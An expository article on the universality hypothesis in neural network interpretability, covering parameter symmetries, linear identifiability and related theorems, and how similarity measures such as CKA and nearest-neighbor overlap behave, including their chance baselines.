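# Evidence for Universal Patterns Inside Neural Networks

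## What it means for networks to share a structure

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained neural networks develop the same internal parts. It comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside trained networks. A modest version is that two copies of one image classifier, trained from different random starting points, contain similar edge detectors. A much broader version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, is that networks of very different kinds converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Much of the disagreement about these claims is over what "the same" means, which is hard to define.

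### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. An input, such as a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies that list by a table of numbers, called its weights, and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results go on to the next layer. Each number in a layer's output is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Training starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and adjusts them over many examples until the final outputs are good. No one specifies in advance what the units in the middle of the network, called hidden units, will compute.

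A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the full list of activations the input produces there. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curved edge. Sometimes a single unit encodes a feature, but often a direction does, meaning a weighted combination of units. A single unit can also respond to unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require more than a correlation for something to count as a feature; changing its activation should also change the network's behavior.

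A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights into these units from cruder curve detectors one step earlier are laid out along an arc. The later unit fires when the earlier ones detect pieces of curve at each point along that arc, and curves of the opposite orientation inhibit it.

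### Where the hypothesis came from

Researchers had long known that networks trained from different starting points reach similar accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether such networks also resemble each other internally. They trained four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet, a 2012 design, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in their random initialization, and their accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers then looked for the unit in a second network whose activations over the validation images correlated best with its own.

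Many units had a near-perfect counterpart in the other network, but many had none. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The figure rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. One-to-one matching may be part of the problem, since one network might use six units to cover the range of human faces where another uses five. So Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit's activation from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. This worked reasonably well in the first layer, using 4.7 units on average, and in the second, using 2.5. It worked poorly in the deeper layers, for reasons they said they did not fully understand. They concluded that networks reliably share some features but not others, and that groups of units can span the same small space even when the individual units differ.

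Five years later, Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, gave the hypothesis its current name and scope. The last of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had seen curve detectors, and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four different vision architectures, and some low-level features also recurred in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also pointed out a weakness in using correlation as a test, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same images despite being different features. They thought a proper demonstration would characterize a feature carefully, find the same feature in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights connecting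 it to its neighbors.

Taking a network apart is slow work, and if structure recurs, researchers don't have to start over with each new model. Olah and colleagues compare the alternative to anatomy in a world where every animal species had an unrelated body plan. In the best case, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features, while in the worst they would study a few important models and hope those stopped changing every year. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) add that much of the field's detailed work is on toy networks, and universality would let its findings transfer to the large ones people use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the idea to language models, where certain attention heads, the components that move information between words, repeatedly appear with the same function of continuing repeated sequences.

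### One function, many insides

Directly comparing the numbers inside two networks doesn't establish whether they share a structure. A network with two hidden units is enough to show why.

Suppose two linear networks, with no ReLU, each compute the ticket price for a party of $x_1$ adults and $x_2$ children. In network A, one hidden unit holds the number of adults and the other holds the number of children. The output is three times the adult unit plus the child unit, so two adults and one child give hidden activations (2, 1) and a price of 7. In network B, one hidden unit holds the size of the party, $x_1 + x_2$, and the other holds the number of adults minus the number of children, $x_1 - x_2$. The output is twice the first unit plus the second, so the same party gives hidden activations (3, 1) and a price of 7. The two networks give the same price for every party, because $2(x_1 + x_2)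 + (x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$, but neither hidden unit in network B holds the number of children.

This is an instance of a general fact. Write $W_1$ for the weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ for the weights out of it, so that the network computes $W_2 W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix $R$. Then

$$(W_2 R^{-1})(R W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

since $R^{-1}$ and $R$ cancel. The hidden layer changes from $W_1 x$ to $R W_1 x$ and the output stays put. In the ticket example $W_1$ is the identity matrix, $W_2$ is $(3, 1)$, and $R$ has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which makes the new output weights $(2, 1)$.

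A ReLU after each hidden unit removes most of this freedom. One adult and two children should pay 5, and network A still charges 5. In network B the surplus is −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the price comes out at 6. Two kinds of change survive:

- Reordering. Units can trade places as long as their weights move with them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d!$ equivalent orderings for a layer of $d$ units. For the 96 channels in the first layer of Li's networks, that is about $10^{150}$.
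- Rescaling. A network C could multiply the adult unit by 10 and cut its outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3. This works for ReLU but not for every nonlinear function.

The list is not even complete, because ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out.

Rescaling can change which inputs the network places close together. In network A, a party of (2, 1) is at distance 1 from a party of (3, 1) and distance 2 from a party of (2, 3), so (3, 1) is nearer. Network B multiplies both distances by $\sqrt{2}$, which keeps the order the same. In network C the distances are 10 and 2, so (2, 3) is nearer, even though every price is unchanged.

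Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that a two-layer linear network can solve its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the inputs trace the shape of an elephant. They also took a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images to resemble a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any image in the training set. Ordinary training does not produce such shapes, but the task allows them. If trained networks do look alike inside, something beyond the task must therefore be responsible, such as a preference for small weights. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest weights all share one geometry, up to rotation and reflection.

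### Four questions for any claim

A claim that networks share structure therefore needs to be made precise. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the universality hypothesis has been a useful heuristic but "lacks operational specification". Answering four questions would provide most of that specification.

Networks can share individual features, the geometry of a representation (which inputs lie near which), circuits, or the weights themselves, and evidence about one of these does not settle whether they share the others. They can also share some aspects of their circuits but not others. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two programming languages. The same concepts had dedicated circuitry in both models, but the models processed those concepts at different depths, and the circuits built up differently over layers.

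Whether two networks share a structure depends on which differences the comparison ignores, and the researcher chooses these. Ignoring the order of units is uncontroversial. A looser comparison also ignores uniform scaling, along with rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. The loosest common choice ignores any invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo such a map, so it seems to make no difference to how the network works. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that this choice can make unrelated networks match. Recording $n$ units on $n$ inputs in each of two networks gives two square matrices, $X$ and $Y$. If both have full rank, the matrix $X^{-1}Y$ maps $X$ exactly onto $Y$. A layer of 1,000 units, tested on 1,000 images, would therefore match a table of random numbers perfectly.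 The paper recommends ignoring no more than rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, partly because distances between inputs tend to agree across trained networks and a looser comparison discards that information.

The right choice also depends on where in the network one looks. Individual units are meaningful directly after a ReLU, because the function acts on each one separately. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out individual units in a transformer's residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to), and that features there may lie in any direction. Two networks trained from different seeds can have the same features pointing in different directions in the residual stream, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that the features line up after a rotation.

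Across which networks? Four seeds of one architecture are a much narrower sample than a set of models with different designs and training data.

A similarity score means little without a null baseline, the score the same method gives when there is nothing to find. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how far the dimensions of a representation recur across 162 trained vision models. The trained models averaged 0.196, while the same procedure gave 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for a representation built from raw image pixels. The models therefore share something beyond chance and beyond the strongest patterns in the images. Untrained networks are another useful baseline because they separate the effects of learning from those of the architecture.

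### From shared seeds to a shared world

People use "universal" for at least four claims of rising strength, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

Li's group tested the weakest claim, that structure recurs across random seeds when networks share the same architecture and data. A stronger claim is that structure recurs across architectures, as curve detectors do in four vision models. A still stronger claim is that it recurs across training data, objectives and even modalities, so that a model trained on pictures comes to resemble one trained on text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similarity between models trained on different image collections, between models trained with and without human labels, and between vision and language models. It adds that the reported similarity grows with model size and performance.

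The strongest claim is that networks agree *because* the structure they share is that of the world. Recurrence alone doesn't establish this, since the networks being compared have much else in common. ImageNet and Places365, for example, are both collections of photographs that people chose to take. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, in which systems agree where their constraints (sensors, data and goals) overlap. A bat and a bee would share some structure and differ in the rest, and neither would be closer to the truth. If all good systems approach one correct model of the world, their remaining differences should be errors. Bosch and colleagues instead expect the differences to be systematic and useful. They cite the bias of many vision networks toward texture, whereas people rely more on shape. *Xeno-Interpretability*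 (2026) points out that a shared structure also need not be one that people can understand.

Researchers also draw a separate distinction between strong and weak universality. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, the models' solutions share only common principles, which each model implements with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their own small networks, trained on operations from group theory, fitted the weak version. The networks always learned algorithms from the same family, but which ones they learned varied with the random seed. Strong universality in this sense could hold across seeds but fail across architectures.

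Barez and colleagues define the two forms slightly differently. Their weak form concerns algorithms and recurring patterns of computation, while their strong form says that the representations themselves converge. Whether ticket networks A and B share a representation in this sense depends entirely on which transformations are allowed. Their representations differ when compared unit by unit but match after a reflection and a uniform stretch. Barez and colleagues consider the strong form less well supported, since the usual evidence for it is similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. They warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

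## What mathematics guarantees about independently trained networks

The two ticket networks had different hidden numbers, but an invertible linear map turned one set into the other. For a large family of real networks, if two networks produce equal outputs, such a map must exist between their last hidden layers. Other theorems give guarantees about earlier layers, distances or even single units, but they assume more about the network or its training.

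### Equal outputs

The basic guarantee comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It covers networks that choose among possible outputs by comparing vectors. The network turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, which is its last hidden layer. It also has a vector $g(y)$ of $M$ numbers for each possible output $y$, such as a class label or the next word. The probability of $y$ is

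$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

so an output becomes more likely as its vector lines up with $f(x)$. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, and so do the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT.

Suppose two such networks have the same $M$ and give identical probabilities for every input. Roeder and colleagues add a diversity condition, which requires the differences between output vectors, $g(a)-g(b)$, to span all $M$ dimensions in each network. Then a single invertible matrix maps the first network's $f(x)$ to the second's for every $x$.

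The proof is short. Dividing the probability of output $a$ by that of output $b$ cancels the sum in the denominator. Since the two networks agree on this ratio, taking logarithms gives

$$(g_1(a)-g_1(b))\cdot f_1(x)=(g_2(a)-g_2(b))\cdot f_2(x).$$

Each pair of outputs supplies one linear equation. If we choose $M$ pairs and put the difference vectors into the columns of matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$, we get $L_1^\top f_1(x)=L_2^\top f_2(x)$. Diversity lets us choose pairs that make both matrices invertible, so $f_2(x)=(L_2^\top)^{-1}L_1^\top f_1(x)$, where the matrix $(L_2^\top)^{-1}L_1^\top$ does not depend on $x$.

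With $M=1$ and only the labels cat and dog, the log-odds of cat over dog are $f(x)$ times the gap $g(\text{cat})-g(\text{dog})$. If that gap is 2 in the first network and 4 in the second, and both networks always give the same odds, then $f(x)$ in the second network must be half of $f(x)$ in the first.

A classifier with $K$ classes has at most $K-1$ independent differences, so it needs $K \geq M+1$, where $M$ is the number of values in its last hidden layer. The smallest GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with $M = 768$ and roughly 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) to choose from. A ten-class image classifier with $M = 512$ does not, because its nine equations leave 503 dimensions free, and two such networks could differ in any way along those dimensions.

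Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, looking for the best linear match between each pair. The last hidden layers matched much better than three earlier layers did. This is the pattern we would expect from the theorem, whose proof covers only the last hidden layer. However, the theorem does not strictly apply to these models, because they have different widths and make different predictions.

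Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that the theorem relates two networks to each other but doesn't relate either one to the world. They prove a stronger result by assuming that data arise in a specific way. In their model, each class has a center on a sphere, each example starts as a point scattered around its class's center, and a one-to-one process turns that point into an image. A classifier that minimizes its loss perfectly then recovers the original points up to a linear map. Real photographs may not arise in anything like this way.

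### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs. According to Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, whether nearly equal outputs imply similar representations depends on how one measures the difference between the outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the two networks' probabilities, weighted by the first network's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map comes close to relating their last hidden layers.

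The construction is easiest to picture with $M=2$. The output vectors are the spokes of a wheel, all of length $\rho$, and the inputs of each class cluster around that class's spoke. A second network has the same spokes in a shuffled order, and each cluster moves with its spoke. Every input keeps the same angle to the correct spoke, but the clusters have different neighbors, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map can undo the change. Lengthening the spokes makes both networks almost certain of the same answers, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, but it doesn't move the clusters. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the average correlation under the best linear match never rose above 0.001.

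The trick works because KL divergence is barely affected by outputs to which both networks assign very low probability. Suppose one network gives a truck photo a one-in-a-million chance of being a horse and the other gives it one in a billion. This difference changes the KL divergence very little, but the log ratio, which the linear identifiability proof relies on, differs by almost 7.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. Their classifiers had only two numbers in the last hidden layer and were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. In one run the truck cluster sat between automobile and ship, and in another between automobile and horse. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their average correlation under the best linear match was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the KL divergence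 between the two was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly identical despite the similar loss. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for arranging ten clusters. With nine or more dimensions, all ten can be the same distance from each other, and swapping two of them is then only a reflection.

To get a guarantee back, Nielsen and colleagues define a distance directly on log-probabilities. Roughly, it rescales each network's log-probabilities by how much they vary, measures how much the gap between the two networks varies across inputs and across outputs, and takes the worst case. If this distance is $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the last hidden layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions in the layer. The bound is therefore informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for the two-dimensional classifiers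 and around 0.00065 for a layer of 768 numbers. The classifiers' actual distance was about 1.55. Still, the distance and the dissimilarity seem to move together even when the distance is well above this threshold. On a small artificial task, widening the networks from 16 to 256 units reduced both.

### What the training procedure selects

Theorems about outputs can't tell us which of many equivalent networks training will find. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights using a few random examples at a time. Their network is a deep linear network sandwiched between two fixed invertible matrices:

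$$f(x)=M^O W_D\cdots W_1 M^I x.$$

Two such networks can differ in depth, in width and in their fixed matrices. They can also receive the inputs through different invertible transformations, a stand-in for one network getting pictures and the other text. Both must predict the same targets, which are a linear function of the underlying data plus random noise, and both must be wide enough to fit that function. The theorem then guarantees that every hidden layer of one network equals every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale.

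Most networks that fit the data perfectly are not aligned like this. As in the ticket example, the next layer can undo any invertible change $T$ to a hidden layer, and almost every choice of $T$ distorts the distances in that layer, so the alignment has to come from SGD. SGD takes steps of finite size on random examples, which makes it behave approximately as if it were minimizing the loss plus a small penalty on the average squared gradient of a single example's loss.

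A network with one hidden unit, $w_2 w_1 x$, shows how the penalty favors some weights over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose fitting the data requires $w_1 w_2 = 6$. The gradient for $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$, and the gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$, so the penalty is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This sum is 37 for weights 1 and 6, 13 for weights 2 and 3, and 12 at the minimum, where both weights are $\sqrt{6}$. For networks with many units, Ziyin and Chuang apply the same reasoning to every transformation $T$. They find that, at the minimum, a layer's activations must vary across the data in the same pattern as the gradients flowing back into that layer. Combined with the requirement that the network fit the data, this condition cancels the fixed matrices and the input transformation, leaving only a rotation free.

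Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the result:

- Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, balances the layers differently and leaves traces of the input transformation in them.
- Gradient flow, an idealized training with infinitely small steps, removes the noise penalty, so the final network depends on its starting weights.
- Transforming the targets changes the hidden layers, even though transforming the inputs does not. They note that this prediction still lacks an experimental test.
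- Training can get stuck at a saddle point, where the network has captured only part of the function.
- Each dataset may contain information that the other lacks.
- The aligned solution may lie in such a steep valley of the loss that steps of finite size can't settle there, a limit known as the edge of stability.

The theorem does not cover training with weight decay, which excludes a great many real training runs. The proof also concerns the minimum of the modified loss and does not show that SGD reaches it. The solution differs from a real vision network, where layers build on each other. In the solution, the intermediate layers all become rotations and do hardly any computing, which is why every layer matches every other one.

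Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, find a different role for weight decay. They study a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input $x$ with a matrix $E$ and reconstructs it with a matrix $W$, so that its output is $WEx$. Changing $W$ can again undo any invertible change to the hidden layer. They prove that gradient flow keeps $EE^\top-W^\top W$ at its starting value throughout training. Two runs with different starting weights therefore end with different distances between inputs in the hidden layer, however much data they use. Adding weight decay, or forcing $W$ to equal $E^\top$, leaves only one possible set of distances. In their experiments, none of the 48 pairs of plain runs had matching distances at any finite sample size, whereas runs with weight decay matched reliably with 4,096 or more samples.

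Weight decay creates agreement in Shi and colleagues' theorem but destroys it in Ziyin and Chuang's because the theorems make different assumptions about the data. Both of Shi and colleagues' runs receive inputs in the same form, so the smallest weights that solve the problem give the same geometry in both. Ziyin and Chuang allow the form to differ. If one network receives some input coordinates stretched tenfold, for example, the smallest weights for that network will generally produce a different geometry. The two papers agree that under gradient flow, the starting weights permanently affect the network.

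### Hard tasks and single units

A linear map or a rotation can still mix units. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to show when individual units must match, up to order and scale, in networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

The key idea is a "used" unit (the paper's term is "axis"). A ReLU unit is used if its input is positive for some data and negative for other data, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. Ticket network A has no used units because the numbers of adults and children are never negative, so its ReLUs never have a negative input to set to zero.

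When the input to a used ReLU crosses zero, the slope of whatever depends on that unit changes abruptly, which leaves a kink. An invertible linear map can stretch and mix values, but it can't erase the kink or move it to other inputs. Suppose two networks match linearly both just before a ReLU and at the next layer. If the first network's units receive $u$ and $v$, its kinks lie where $u=0$ and where $v=0$. If the second network's units receive $u+v$ and $u-v$, its kinks lie where $u=-v$ and where $u=v$. Because these kinks occur at different inputs, no linear map can match the next layers, which contradicts the assumption. The second network's used units must therefore receive $u$ and $v$ themselves, up to order and scale.

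How many units must match depends on the task. Let $m$ be the fewest used units that a network of this design needs in that layer to solve the task, and let $d$ be the layer's width. Then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units match. For example, if a task needs at least 60 used units in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the units match. Yamins and Nayebi call a task hard when it needs a large fraction of the layer's units.

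A linear match at adjacent layers throughout the network is a strong assumption. Yamins and Nayebi's second result assumes a linear match only at the last layer, and linear identifiability is one way to get something close to that. The values at any layer are weighted sums of the ReLU outputs one layer back. If two networks agree on those values up to a linear map, the same function can be written as two sums, one over each network's units. This tells us little if the networks have redundant units, because duplicates can share the same total weight in infinitely many ways. For minimal networks, which have no such redundancy, Yamins and Nayebi prove that the two sums must use the same units, except for a set of weight settings with zero volume. The units one layer back therefore match, which gives a linear match at that layer, and the argument repeats toward the input, a process they call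 "zippering".

For real networks, the match at the last layer is only approximate, and the error can grow by a constant factor with each layer back. If that factor were 2, ten layers would multiply the error by 1,024. Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating these constants for real architectures to future work.

They conclude that convergence is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but minimality is a demanding condition. They argue that real networks use a fair share of their units, since larger models keep improving, but acknowledge that measuring this would take experiments such as removing units or narrowing layers. Although the exceptional weight settings have zero volume, training doesn't pick weights at random and could in principle favor them. The researchers see no immediate reason why it would.

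The evidence on single units is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds that match almost linearly before each ReLU but much less well after it. They take the gap as a sign that the ReLUs contribute meaningfully to the computation. It also means that the units are some way from matching up to a positive scale, since units that did would still match after the ReLU. Li and colleagues' AlexNet copies were even further from this, since most units in their deeper layers lacked a good partner. I take this as evidence against exact unit matching in those networks, but not against the theorem, whose conditions the networks may well violate.

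For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi expect matching parts inside the attention and feed-forward components. In the residual stream, where single units have no special role, they expect only a linear match.

### Many tasks, large capacity and simplicity

Contravariance theory compares two networks trained on the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) predicts that networks trained on different tasks and data will converge too, and gives three informal reasons.

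The multitask argument is that fewer representations can do many tasks well than can do a few. Each new task rules out some candidates but can't rule out all of them, because output weights can undo an invertible change to the hidden layer however many tasks there are. Additional tasks can therefore determine what information a layer must contain without determining the distances between its representations of different inputs. They also help in other ways, such as adding output vectors, which makes the diversity condition easier to meet. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem is a related and more precise result, but it assumes a shared task. Ziyin and Chuang's result on transformed targets suggests that changing the task can change the representation.

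The capacity argument is that a larger network is more likely to be one that can express the best representation, so large networks should converge on it. This assumes that there is one best representation, but the linear networks above have infinitely many that are equally good at the task. Experiments support the argument better than theory does. Besides Nielsen and colleagues' result on width, Roeder and colleagues trained networks to match patches of CIFAR-10 images and found that linear similarity rose as the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192. Wider networks were more alike in these tests, but they may not have been approaching a unique optimum.

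Simplicity, the last of the three mechanisms, may be the most promising, depending on how we define it. Huh and colleagues propose that deep networks are biased toward simple fits to the data, and that the bias is stronger in larger networks. But a bias toward simple *functions* can't favor one of two networks that compute the same function. Ziyin and Chuang make this point about their own model, and conclude that none of Huh and colleagues' three mechanisms explains the alignment there. However, they also describe their gradient penalty as pushing activations and gradients to be as simple as possible, meaning small, and someone who counts that as a simplicity bias could read their theorem as support. A bias toward small weights also selects a single geometry in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues, as long as both runs use the same form of data.

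Huh and colleagues do work out one case mathematically. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. An ideal learner of this kind represents observations $a$ and $b$ by vectors whose inner product is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Imagine that every event in the world has exactly one photo and one caption, and that no two events share either. Photos then co-occur at the same rates as their captions, so an ideal image learner and an ideal text learner end up with the same inner products. The caption "a dog" fits millions of photos, of course. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, and suggest that in other cases the information the two signals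 share would cap the agreement.

Even in an idealized world like this one, the choice of training loss matters. Shi and colleagues compare two contrastive losses, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a finite model of it. With enough data, the two learners agree on the order of all distances, and so on every input's nearest neighbors, but they disagree on the distances themselves. If the InfoNCE learner's squared distance between two inputs is $D$, the spectral learner's approaches

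$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is a setting called the temperature. At $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73, so the second is no longer twice the first. More data never removes this difference. Agreement on order can take a lot of data too. In their simulations, 94 of 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight inputs identically after $2^{34}$ examples, about 17 billion.

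Shi and colleagues then wrote down predictions and tested their theorems on image networks that do not meet the theorems' assumptions. They trained the networks on CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks agreed less than the theory predicted, differing even about nearest neighbors. Allowing for a curved relationship between the two networks' distances explained a median of only 15% of the mismatch that remained after a straight-line fit. Some predictions from the autoencoder theorem held. For example, networks with weight decay agreed on distances in all 96 pairs at 250,000 images. But networks without weight decay also agreed on neighbors in all 96 pairs, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable.

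### From idealized networks to deployed ones

These results are hard to apply to two deployed language models from different companies. Linear identifiability is an immediate problem because the models probably split text into different tokens, so they don't choose among the same outputs, let alone with the same probabilities. Someone with access to the weights can still check some of the premises. They can use linear algebra to test whether the output vectors are diverse enough, and they can estimate the share of used units in a layer by removing units and retraining.

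The counterexamples carry over to real networks more easily than the guarantees, because one case is enough to disprove a general claim. Nielsen and colleagues' theorem covers the kind of output layer used in GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a small KL divergence between two such models' outputs does not prove that they are similar inside. The theorem does not show how often trained models with similar outputs differ internally.

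The positive theorems are probably most useful as a source of experiments, such as varying the weight decay, transforming the targets, or looking for matching units in the feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream. If a theorem's prediction fails, at least one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold for the network being tested, as with Shi and colleagues' image networks.

The theory is least developed for the middle layers, where features like curve detectors are found. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability there as an open problem. Yamins and Nayebi offer an answer for minimal networks, but nobody yet knows how close deployed models are to minimal. Researchers therefore still have to measure whether the middle layers of two real models match.

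## How similarity is measured and how chance inflates it

Researchers usually use either centered kernel alignment (CKA) or mutual nearest-neighbor overlap to measure whether the middle layers of two real networks match. They run the same $n$ inputs, or $n$ matched pairs such as photos and their captions, through the two networks and record one layer's activations from each. This gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The tables can have different widths, so both scores compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network instead of comparing units directly.

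### Two scores

To compute linear CKA, subtract each column's mean and take the inner product of every pair of rows. The inner product is positive when two inputs differ from the average input in similar directions and negative when they differ in opposite directions. The results fill two $n\times n$ tables, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, and CKA measures how nearly proportional these are:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

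where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues recommend it partly because it can pair up corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, which earlier measures could not do reliably.

Neighbor overlap uses less information. For each input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs nearest to it in each network. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

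$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose two networks each have one unit in the layer and place five inputs along a line as follows.

| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog | dog |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat | cat |
| horse | 3 | 6 | dog | car |
| car | 7 | 7 | truck | horse |
| truck | 8 | 11 | car | car |

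With $k=1$, the cat, the dog and the truck each have the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. With $k=2$, only one of the horse's two neighbors differs, and the overlap rises to 0.9. CKA for a single unit is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.89 here.

CKA stays the same under reordering, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and the centering step means it also stays the same when every input's activations shift by the same amount. Neighbor overlap based on ordinary distance is unaffected by all of these, and by any other change that keeps each input's $k$ nearest neighbors the same. If network B put the truck at 100 instead of 11, every nearest neighbor would stay the same and the overlap would still be 0.6, but CKA would fall from 0.89 to 0.49.

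The overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are roughly the nearest 1%, but out of 16,384 they are the nearest 0.06%, so matching neighbors in the larger set requires much finer distinctions. Adding inputs also changes which inputs the score averages over. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) separates these effects by scoring a fixed set of inputs while the pool of possible neighbors grows.

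### What unrelated representations score

Two unrelated representations score above zero on average on both measures. If the networks are unrelated, B's $k$ neighbors of an input are a random draw from the $n-1$ other inputs, so each of A's $k$ neighbors is in B's list with probability $k/(n-1)$. This is also the neighbor overlap expected by chance, regardless of the width of the layers. In the example above, it is 0.25 for $k=1$ and 0.5 for $k=2$, which makes the overlap of 0.9 less impressive. For $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, it is about 0.0098.

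For CKA it does. Fill $X$ and $Y$ with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, with $d$ columns each. Every entry of $X^\top Y$ is then a sum of $n$ products that each have mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, which makes the numerator about $nd^2$. In $X^\top X$, the $d$ diagonal entries are sums of $n$ squares, so each is about $n$ and contributes $n^2$. The other entries, roughly $d^2$ of them, contribute $n$ each, as before. The total is $dn^2+d^2n=nd(n+d)$. The same goes for $Y$, so

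$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, pure noise scores 0.5 when layers have 1,024 units and 0.8 when they have 4,096. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.04 would take almost 100,000 inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for layers of different widths, which amounts to the geometric mean of the scores for the two widths. With 1,024 inputs, a noise layer of 1,024 units therefore scores about 0.63 against one of 4,096.

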